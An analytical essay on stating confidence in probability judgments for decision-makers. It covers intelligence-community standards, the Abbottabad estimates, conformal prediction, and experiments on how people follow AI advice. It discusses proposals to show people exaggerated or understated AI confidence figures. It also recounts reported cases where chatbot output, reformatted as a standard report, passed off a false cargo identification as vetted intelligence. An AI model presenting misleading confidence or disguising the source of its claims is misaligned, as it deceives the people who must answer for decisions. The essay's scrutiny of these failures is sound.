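Two identical probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, describe an analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election. The analyst may have studied the race rigorously and found it even, or may know nothing about either candidate. More research would probably change the estimate much more in the second case.

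A percentage does not show how much of the doubt comes from missing information and how much from chance. Technicians could in principle find out whether an intruder is in the network, but even with complete logs they might not be able to tell whether the intruder will start destroying files tonight.

Analytic confidence is how well founded a probability judgment is, not how high the probability is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires US intelligence agencies to keep the two apart. The directive, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, gives analysts a choice of two sets of terms for probabilities.

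| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts may separately state high or low confidence, based on their reasoning, the quantity and quality of their sources, and their understanding of the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. They should also explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, which new facts would change it. Following these rules, the hospital's system might report: "It is very likely that an intruder is active on the clinical network. Confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on one log that nobody has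 checked."

The separation has not ended the confusion, according to a 2019 critique from the National Intelligence University (released in 2024). It argues that the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies used different criteria, and that the same factors matter for both probability and confidence. As an example of a combination it considers nonsensical, it gives a report that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, followed by a statement of low confidence in that judgment.

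President George W. Bush received a similar briefing in 2007. Analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria had a military purpose. But as Friedman and Zeckhauser recount, CIA director Michael Hayden told Bush that he could give only "low confidence" that it was part of a weapons programme, because the CIA could not find the other parts of such a programme. Bush decided not to strike.

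The combination makes sense if "confidence" refers to evidence about the particular case. A doctor can tell an untested patient that they almost certainly don't have a given rare disease. The probability may be accurate, but it comes from how rare the disease is, not from anything the doctor knows about this patient. But the university is right to criticize the wording, since few readers would guess that meaning from "low confidence".

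Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single confidence level with three separate judgments:

- *Reliability of the evidence* is how far the estimate depends on facts about the case and not on earlier assumptions.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely informed people could disagree about the right estimate.
- *Responsiveness* is how much the estimate might change with information that analysts could obtain in the time available.

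The strength of the evidence, the range of opinion and how much new information could change an estimate can vary independently. Climate scientists base their estimates on detailed simulations, but different models can still give quite different results. In a hospital, two technicians might agree about a single unchecked log while a second log is on its way. The evidence would be weak and the range of opinion narrow, but the second log could change their estimate a lot.

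Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the idea on 223 national security officials. One scenario proposed a raid to free hostages and gave a 60% or 75% chance that they were in the building. The researchers also randomly varied the description of how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed, and whether more investigation could change their estimate. All three factors affected how the officials judged the proposals. This shows that professionals can use these distinctions, but it does not show that using them leads to better decisions.

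### The Abbottabad estimates

In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, analyse the estimates he received. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the probability that he was there at 95%. Most advisers put it at about 80%, the CIA's Michael Morell at 60%, and some as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50-50.

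Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that there was a logical way to combine the numbers. Imagine two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting a red one. In the same way, if four estimates from the meeting are equally plausible, the combined probability is their average:

(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 69%

Obama's 50-50 was well below this, so he seems to have given extra weight to the low estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that people tend to be cautious when estimates conflict and often fall back on 50-50 when a situation is complicated.

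The estimates need not count equally. The lowest one came from a "red team" whose job was to question the evidence, so they think it deserved less weight. The team leader was close to the hunt and might have known the evidence better or trusted it too much. If an estimate of 80% is twice as credible as one of 40%, counting it twice gives a combined figure of (80 + 80 + 40)/3, or about 67%.

Averaging probabilities can go badly wrong when people have different evidence. Suppose two analysts both start with a 5% probability that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and goes up to 30%. The other learns that the country's air force is holding unannounced exercises and goes up to 40%. Someone who knew both facts should probably be above 40%, but the average is 35%. This was less of a problem in the Abbottabad debate because, according to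 Morell, everyone was looking at the same intelligence. He attributed the differences in their estimates to past experience, and his own doubts came partly from the CIA's mistakes about Iraqi weapons.

In the 2014 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts combine their estimates before presenting them to the president, because analysts know the evidence and each other's work better than the president does. But a president who saw only the combined figure of 69% would not know that anyone disagreed. Obama asked Morell why his estimate was so much lower than the team leader's, and the 2017 paper treats that exchange as a useful part of the decision. Presenting the combined figure with the spread of estimates would have let the analysts do the combining and still let Obama ask about the disagreement.

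### When a range matters

A point estimate is all the director needs to make an immediate choice between disconnecting and staying connected. Suppose a full examination of the logs would put the probability of an intrusion at either 0.70 or 0.95, with a 32% chance of the first and a 68% chance of the second. The average is 0.87. Using the earlier harms of 20 for a needless shutdown and 5 for a missed intrusion, the expected loss from disconnecting now is

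0.32 × (0.30 × 20) + 0.68 × (0.05 × 20) = 1.92 + 0.68 = 2.6

This is the same as the loss at a plain 0.87, and the loss from staying connected is also unchanged, at 4.35. Each loss is a linear function of the probability, so only the average probability matters. A director who refused to disconnect because the true figure might be 0.70 would be giving that possibility more weight than its 32% chance warrants.

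Many people prefer clear odds to unclear ones. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and most decision theorists consider it a mistake. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that caution belongs in the assessment of outcomes, not in the probabilities. Lowering a probability estimate out of caution makes a raid less likely, but it also makes a warning of a terrorist attack easier to ignore.

A range can lose information. If the screen showed only "0.70 to 0.95", the director might reasonably assume that the average was the midpoint, 0.825, when it is actually higher.

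But the director may be able to wait, and in that case the range matters because it crosses the 0.80 threshold. Suppose a ten-minute check would reveal whether the better figure is 0.70 or 0.95. The director would stay connected at 0.70 and disconnect at 0.95, for an expected loss of

0.32 × (0.70 × 5) + 0.68 × (0.05 × 20) = 1.12 + 0.68 = 1.8

The check's value of information is therefore 0.8 units, before subtracting any harm from the delay. A range of 0.85 to 0.90, as in the earlier question about where the traffic came from, would give no reason to wait.

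A wide range alone does not justify waiting, because there may be nothing more to learn in time, so Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report responsiveness as well as a point estimate. In their three hypothetical situations, the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70%. If a needless raid and a missed opportunity are equally bad, the threshold for raiding is 50%. The last column shows how often waiting a month would then reverse a decision to raid.

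| Situation | Possible estimates after a month | Chance of falling below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Little left to learn | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 0% |
| Small changes likely | 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (20%) or 0% (5%) | 5% |
| Decisive evidence possible | 100% (a 35% chance), 70% (50%) or 0% (15%) | 15% |

The possible later estimates have to average 70% in every row, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it now. The same rule provides a simple test for software. If the hospital's system reports 0.87 and also predicts that the next log will raise the figure to 0.95, with no chance that it will fall, at least one of those outputs is wrong.

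Responsiveness helps explain why Obama acted when he did. When officials first told him about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to collect more information. By spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to do so, and waiting increased the risk that the people inside would notice the surveillance and leave. In their later paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed.

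Analysts were more certain about al-Kibar than about Abbottabad, but the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon and there was still more to learn. Bush could therefore wait, while Obama had much less to gain from waiting. The comparison is persuasive, though it relies partly on participants' memoirs, and the two operations carried different political risks.

The later paper also gives an ethical reason to look beyond the average. Courts require evidence about the particular defendant and do not convict people just because their guilt is likely. Suppose a commander hears that a building is 87% likely to be a military site, only because 87% of similar buildings in the district are. The expected loss from a strike may be the same as if someone had observed weapons there, but many people would think the strike much harder to justify.

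### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarizes an explanation by Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania, which uses the example of a program classifying a grainy picture of a small animal. The program may be unable to distinguish between a squirrel, a weasel and a muskrat, but can rule out a truck. It would return the set of three animals, and a larger set would indicate more uncertainty.

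For the hospital's alarms, the method could work like this:

1. Start with a model that assigns a probability to each possible cause of an alarm.
2. Choose a score for how poorly a cause fits the model's prediction. A simple one is 1 minus the cause's probability.
3. Take past alarms with known causes that the model did not see in training, and calculate the score of the true cause for each.
4. Find the cut-off that 95% of these scores do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.94.
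5. For a new alarm, keep every cause with a score of 0.94 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.06.

Suppose the model assigns tonight's alarm a probability of 0.87 for an intruder, 0.08 for a contractor's test, 0.03 for maintenance and 0.02 for a faulty sensor. The conformal prediction set contains the intruder and the contractor's test, so the director knows which alternative to rule out first. Conformal prediction works with almost any model. The model's probabilities don't need to be calibrated, because the cut-off for including a cause in the set comes from past results.

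The 95% applies to alarms on average, not to tonight's alarm. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 alarms come from medical devices. The sets could miss the true cause of all 40, plus ten others, and still be right 95% of the time. If tonight's alarm came from an infusion pump, the set would then omit the true cause. Roth notes that any group making up less than 5% of cases could have no coverage.

One remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but groups often overlap. An alarm might come from a medical device, in an old building, at night. Roth described newer methods that keep the chosen rate within many overlapping groups, as long as someone specifies the groups in advance. This guarantee is stronger, but it is still an average over each group. Distribution shift, where new alarms stop resembling past ones, can also invalidate the basic method's guarantee, although Roth said that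 one of the newer methods can tolerate unexpected shifts.

A set may also be a poor match for the director's decision. If the only possible answers are "intruder" and "no intruder", a cut-off of 0.94 puts both in the set whether the probability of an intruder is 0.87 or 0.60. The director should disconnect at 0.87 and stay connected at 0.60, so the probability is more useful for that choice. The set is more useful earlier, when technicians are deciding which explanations to check.

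## How people respond to a stated confidence

The calculations so far assume that the director takes the stated confidence of 0.87 at face value, compares it with the threshold of 0.80 and acts on the result. In experiments, however, people often accept confident advice that is wrong and reject hesitant advice that is right. Some researchers have therefore proposed showing people a figure other than the calibrated one. This may help in certain settings, but it creates a problem for someone who has to answer for the decision.

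### Following wrong advice

People show automation bias even when they are free to ignore the machine. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. It is tempting to say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

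In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People working alone got 46% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

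Relying on the chatbot could be reasonable. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 87% of the time, they would get about 66% of the problems right, compared with 46% alone. They would do better than they did alone with any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time. An authorizer who distrusted every machine would lose that benefit. But the same reliance also leads people to accept wrong answers, and a hospital director may make only a few high-stakes authorizations in a career.

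In two further experiments, Shaw and Nave added time pressure, then payment and immediate feedback for each answer. Correct chatbot answers made up for some of the accuracy people lost under time pressure, and wrong ones lowered accuracy with or without it. Payment and feedback may have weakened the tendency to follow wrong answers but did not remove it. Giving the director more time, or reminding them how much is at stake, may therefore not be enough to keep them from following a wrong answer.

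Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the research as important for anyone who manages people, but the experiments used problems where intuition is misleading, so wrong advice sounded right. A technician might more easily reject a wrong explanation of a network alarm if it conflicted with something they knew. The chatbot also stated its wrong answers confidently without giving a percentage, so the experiments don't show whether a modest one would have made people more careful.

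### Labels that gave away the answer

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, varied the stated confidence. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had written the system's answers in advance and made ten of the 20 correct.

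Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with "calibrated" labels and by only two points on those with "miscalibrated" labels. But a label counted as calibrated if the system was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. A system that is calibrated in the usual sense is still wrong about 13% of the time when its stated confidence is 0.87, and each of those errors would count as miscalibrated under the experiment's definition.

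The calibrated labels therefore revealed whether the advice was right. Anyone who accepted the high-confidence answers and ignored the low-confidence ones would never have been misled on those puzzles. Real confidence figures would allow this only if they separated true claims from false ones perfectly, so the 20-point gain is weak evidence of how much better calibration would help a hospital.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of miscalibration from that of the label itself. Whenever the advice was wrong, the miscalibrated label was "high" and the calibrated label was "low". People were more likely to abandon a correct first answer for the system's wrong one when the label was "high", as we would expect if they simply believed the label. Each condition also used different puzzles, in the same order for everyone.

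The results are better evidence that labels strongly influence people. When the system was right but its label was "low", people who had started with a wrong answer were about six times as likely to keep a wrong answer as to correct it. When the label was "high", they were about half as likely to keep a wrong answer as to correct it. Yet the high and low labels matched the truth on only eight of 15 puzzles, hardly better than chance. An underconfident system could therefore lead a director to miss a real intrusion, and an overconfident one could lead to a needless shutdown.

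### Correcting for how probabilities feel

People may also give an accurate percentage too much or too little weight. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A standard formula converts a stated probability p into the weight it carries in a decision:

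w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The constant γ sets the size of the distortion, and a value of 1 means no distortion. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used 0.71, an estimate for Americans, in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*. At that value, a probability of 0.87 is weighted at about 0.75. A director who decided intuitively might therefore stay connected even if they fully trusted the figure.

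Nizri and colleagues tried reversing the formula so that the displayed number would feel like the true probability. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Four groups saw either a program's original probabilities or calibrated ones, with or without the prospect-theory correction. A fifth group saw corrected probabilities with random outcomes.

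Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's actions followed the figures, perhaps because the original figures were already fairly good. Their expected calibration error was 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans, which would be hard to notice in 20 cases. Adding the correction to the calibrated figures made people's actions follow them significantly more closely in both experiments, but it did not change how much people said they trusted the system.

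People can follow a stated figure closely and still decide badly, because the right action also depends on the consequences of being wrong. At a 30% chance of rain, a couple planning an outdoor wedding may sensibly move it indoors, while someone planning a short walk may sensibly go. Nizri and colleagues measured the link between stated figures and people's actions, but not whether those actions made sense given the consequences.

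The correction also misleads a director who has learned to compare the displayed probability with the threshold. For a true probability of 0.75 to feel like 0.75, the screen has to show about 0.87. That is above the 0.80 threshold, so this director would disconnect, although staying connected is the better choice at 0.75. The correction could help a director who decides by feel, but the software can't detect which method a director uses.

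In experiments reported in 2022, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that people's final answers were more accurate when the system advising them appeared more confident than it was. This can happen if the advice is good and people would otherwise give it too little weight. Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggeration can strengthen automation bias when people can't see that the stated confidence doesn't match the system's accuracy, and they consider it especially risky where a person is accountable for the outcome.

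That objection is convincing for an authorizer. After a needless shutdown, the director would have to explain why the clinics closed, and saying "the system was 87% sure" would be false. Exaggeration might raise accuracy across thousands of small decisions, but it takes part of the judgment away from the person who answers for it. A screen could instead show the true probability next to the hospital's threshold, which might also stop a director from underweighting a high figure, although none of these experiments tested such a display.

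### Helping with a decision or teaching judgment

An understated figure can be useful for a different purpose, teaching people to state better probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people learn to do this by watching an AI system state its own probabilities. In the experiment, 300 people without medical training looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer.

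They first judged 100 cells and learned the truth after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI model's conclusion after each. Finally, they judged 180 cells without feedback or help, for a possible bonus that rewarded accurate probabilities. The model was right about 94% of the time, and each of three groups saw its conclusions in a different form:

- its original probabilities, which understated how often it was right
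- recalibrated probabilities, which matched its accuracy and were usually close to 0% or 100%
- only the words "blast" or "non-blast"

Calibration error, measured as the reliability component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among the people who saw the understated probabilities and hardly changed in the other two groups.

This is probably because the participants were much less accurate than the model. They classified only about 70% of the cells correctly at first, yet almost half of their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The recalibrated model was justifiably that certain about more than 80% of the cells, but this made it a poor example for beginners. The understated probabilities were closer to how certain the participants should have been, given their own ability.

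People learned to be more cautious in general, and there was no sign that they had learned which cells were difficult. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, and the understated probabilities did not clearly improve people's ability to tell blasts from other cells. The test came in the same session as the practice, so nobody knows whether the caution would last.

A display that teaches well can do harm during a real decision. If the true probability of an intrusion is 0.87 but the screen shows 0.70, the director wrongly stays connected. In a training exercise, the same understated figure might teach caution to a director who treats every alarm as certain. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* makes the same distinction. It rejects secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty and recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and openly explaining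 any version altered for teaching.

### Confidence that fits what the person knows

Even someone who interprets a calibrated figure correctly may have trouble combining it with their own knowledge. Suppose a contractor sometimes tests a hospital network's defences by imitating a typical attack. The hospital's director knows the test schedule, but the system has no access to it. On test nights the hospital also stops its maintenance work, so the weaker alarms have fewer harmless causes.

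| | Real intrusions when the system states 0.70 | Real intrusions when the system states 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Test scheduled, director doubtful | 17 of 20 (85%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| No test, director worried | 53 of 80 (66%) | 77 of 80 (96%) |
| All nights | 70 of 100 (70%) | 87 of 100 (87%) |

The system is perfectly calibrated at both figures, but on test nights the director should disconnect at 0.70 and stay connected at 0.87. A director who trusts higher figures more than lower ones will make the wrong choice.

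*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a property that rules this out. A system's confidence is perfectly aligned with a person's if the claim never becomes less likely to be true when one's confidence rises and the other's does not fall. The two need not agree or state similar numbers. In the table, the chance of an intrusion falls from 85% to 50% as the system's figure rises while the director stays doubtful, so the two are not aligned.

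With perfect alignment, the best rule is to act when the system's stated confidence is above a single cut-off, which depends on the person's own confidence. For example, a worried director might disconnect at any figure above 0.75, and a doubtful one only above 0.92.

In an earlier experiment, 703 participants predicted the outcome of a card game and stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI system's confidence. The researchers varied the alignment by showing groups different mixes of cards, and for one group they improved the alignment by adjusting the AI system. Participants generally made better decisions when the alignment was closer.

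The 2026 paper adds that alignment should make a system easier to learn to use. If a person has four levels of confidence and the system has 13, the person has to learn the best action for each of 52 combinations without alignment, but only four cut-offs with it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this with computer programs that learned from the recorded decisions of people in two experiments. Programs that assumed alignment learned faster on every task except guessing people's incomes from census data, even though the alignment was never perfect. How fast people themselves would learn is still unknown.

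A hospital could not easily measure alignment, because it would need to record both the director's own confidence and the true cause for many alarms. In the example, it would be easier to enter the contractor's schedule into the system. More generally, alignment is a good reason to find out what information the authorizer usually has that the software lacks.

### Forming a judgment first

People can compare a system's confidence with their own only if they form their own view first. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 23 experienced players in a trivia tournament. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. Someone who always picked the better of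 the two AI answers would have been right 78% of the time, so people and software together did better than either could alone.

The confidence scores seem to have contributed little to this success. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. Nitrogen was right, and the players kept it as their answer. When teams relied on the scores to decide, they were right only 52% of the time, though this figure is uncertain because players cited the scores in just 2.2% of decisions. The scores were also hard to compare, because different people had built the systems and 93% from one did not mean the same as 93% from another. A hospital could have the same difficulty comparing scores from two security products.

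Forming a judgment first can also make people stubborn. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI system agreed with it, the team failed to switch to a correct answer 64.5% of the time. A director who has decided that an alarm is false might likewise trust the one tool that agrees. Gor and colleagues observed the teams but didn't vary the scores or explanations, so they can't show exactly what caused each choice.

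In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of prior confidence in an experiment with 27 people solving visual puzzles. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that someone would adopt a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%. This is sensible if people are more confident when they are right, but harmful if they are just as confident when they are wrong.

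None of these studies randomly assigned some people to judge first and others to see the advice first, so they can't establish which order leads to better decisions. Asking for a judgment first does at least record what the person thought without the system. In the hospital, the director can't form a completely independent view, because the alarm itself is the system's claim. But the head of IT could examine the logs and write down an estimate before seeing the 0.87.

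### Numbers, words and explanations

Cohen and colleagues also compared ways of presenting the same kind of advice. In one experiment, 80 people answered ten logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Everyone saw the AI's answer, which was right on six of the ten. Some also saw the AI's probability for each option, or an explanation written by either an expert or the AI.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
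|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%, and only the people who saw AI explanations scored higher. Showing probabilities did not improve scores over showing the answer alone. Even with AI explanations, people failed to find the right answer on more than half of the questions the AI got wrong.

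Explanations were less helpful with visual puzzles. In an experiment with 100 people, those without AI help solved about 25% of the puzzles, and those with any form of AI help solved 54% to 61%. The group that saw probabilities scored highest, but the differences between the forms of help could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its written explanation found the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 38% for people who saw probabilities, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

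The contrast may arise because people can check a written argument about a written question line by line, whereas a description of a visual pattern may sound convincing but be hard to check. If so, an explanation of the hospital's alarm should point to something a technician can verify, such as a login from an unfamiliar machine at a particular time. Each group in these experiments had only 20 people, and the visual-puzzle groups did not all use the same AI model, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

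The visual puzzles also showed that people can overlook useful information in a set of probabilities. The researchers applied a simple rule to the answers of people who had seen the AI's probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have scored 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% people scored when they decided for themselves. Because the researchers scored the rule after the experiment, it may do less well on new puzzles. The result still supports choosing a threshold before an alarm goes off, when the director has time to think.

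Confidence can be stated in words instead of numbers. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels partly because researchers disagree about what percentages mean. For example, 75% counted as high confidence in one study and medium in another. But labels can hide the distinction an authorizer needs. Under the US intelligence directive, "very likely" means 80% to 95%. That whole range meets the director's threshold of 0.80, so the phrase would be good enough in this case. If the threshold were 0.90, the director could not tell from "very likely" whether to disconnect.

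Confidence can also be stated as a range, although people may mistake its midpoint for the best estimate. None of these experiments presented the same confidence as a number, a word and a range, so they don't show which form leads to the best decisions. The reason to give the director a number is that the threshold calculation needs one. A short phrase or a range could accompany the number, as long as it doesn't replace it.

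### Tests with soldiers

Most participants in these experiments had no professional experience with the task, so the results are hard to apply to a military commander. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The study limited the public sample to people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, to make them similar to the cadets.

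Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds, each with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

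Participants read a description of how well prepared the adviser was, rather than a probability. In the high-confidence version, it had "undergone extensive testing and training"; in the low-confidence version, it was still in testing and training. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after high-confidence advice as after low-confidence advice, while the matched sample of the public responded to both about equally. Telling trained users how thoroughly a system has been tested may therefore influence them even without a percentage.

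Cadets were clearly less prone to automation bias on this task than the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed their answers to match wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

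Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, about 45% of trials. The number of trials matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% probably includes many people who already had the right answer and kept it. Keeping a right answer would not be algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

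The cadets' training may have made them more careful, but the study can't establish this. They scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, so they needed advice less. The statistical analysis adjusted for practice scores but not for every difference between people who choose a military academy and people who don't. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common.

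The experiment resembles the work of someone identifying aircraft on a screen more than that of a commander. A cadet could check the advice against a picture and a short list of features. A commander usually can't inspect the evidence that directly and depends on analysts and software that have already chosen what to present. In the survey, nobody died if an answer was wrong, no superior was waiting for a decision, and participants hadn't seen the system succeed for months beforehand. Long experience of success might make a commander trust the system too much, while fear of killing civilians might make them trust it too little.

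Some evidence supports the second possibility. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the summary quoted by Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, particularly when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explanations of the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and encouraged people to consider the recommendations more carefully. The experiments imitated targeting work more closely than the aircraft task did, but the participants knew that they were in a study and that no real strike would follow.

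The Australian Army Research Centre recorded what people did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, because it considered surveys alone inadequate. Its results suggest that people may sometimes ignore a system's information. If they do so in practice, improving the calibration of a confidence figure would not change their decisions, and an organization could discover the problem only by watching its own authorizers use the system in exercises.

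## How uncertainty is lost before it reaches the authorizer

In most of these experiments, people saw the system's answer directly. A commander or hospital director usually receives it through other people, who summarize it, combine it with other findings and write a report. Each of them may state as fact something they were told was only probable.

Suppose someone tells the director, "There is an intruder on the clinical network." That statement depends on three steps. The hospital's inventory has to be right that the machine belongs to the clinical network (0.95), the system has to interpret the traffic correctly (0.90), and the technician has to summarize the result accurately (0.92). If each figure assumes that the earlier steps went well, the probability that the whole chain is sound is

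0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.79

This is just below the director's threshold of 0.80. Everyone in the chain had good reason to trust their own part, but the director hears an unqualified statement and has no figure to compare with the threshold.

### The Chinese ship report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake, according to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, Ynetnews' summary of CNN's account.

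| Stage | What happened | Doubt that could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo list | A cargo list may be vague, incomplete or false |
| Interpretation | The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo | It may be unclear which source, if any, supports the identification |
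| Report | The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format | Readers may not know that a chatbot identified the cargo |
| Operation | The military prepared to board the ship | Those preparing may assume that someone has checked the report |

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. On the analyst's screen, the identification was plainly a chatbot's answer, but the standard format made it look like the kind of document military decision-makers are used to trusting. Under the US intelligence directive described earlier, analysts should explain what causes the uncertainty in their judgments, but software can reproduce the layout and tone of a careful report without anyone having done that work.

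The format can also hide how unlikely a claim was to begin with. Suppose one in 1,000 ships that analysts examine carries nuclear components. A chatbot that never misses such a cargo, but wrongly reports one on 1% of the other ships, would produce about ten false reports for each true one, so each report would have about a 9% chance of being right. Analysts presumably had some reason to look at this ship, so its real odds may have been quite different, but a reader would need to know that reason to judge the report.

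Accounts of CNN's story mention no probability or confidence level, so it is not publicly known whether the report expressed any doubt. A confidence level from the chatbot might not have helped much, because a model can output a high one without having found the evidence, as the document tests showed.

A late decision to look at the report more closely stopped the boarding. Nobody has published the exact question that officials asked, but they needed to know where the claim came from. An analyst who believed the chatbot could have answered "How sure are you?" with "Very sure," whereas asking who identified the cargo, and from which document, would have led back to the chatbot. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, it remains unclear which checks the report had passed before that closer look, and whether the analyst knew about the error.

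The late discovery is weak evidence that the military's checks work. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before an operation, and one source said this was not the only such error. The story depends on anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the command where the intelligence originated responded to its questions.

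### The outdated record at Minab

An error can also enter the chain before any software interprets the data. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the same war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

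The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance. By 2018 the site had brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The military's main database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The military had at least two chances to catch the mistake. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The military's targeting systems also carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which draws on CNN's reporting. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american* adds that a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could go on the strike list. Sources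 told CNN that senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway to save time, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

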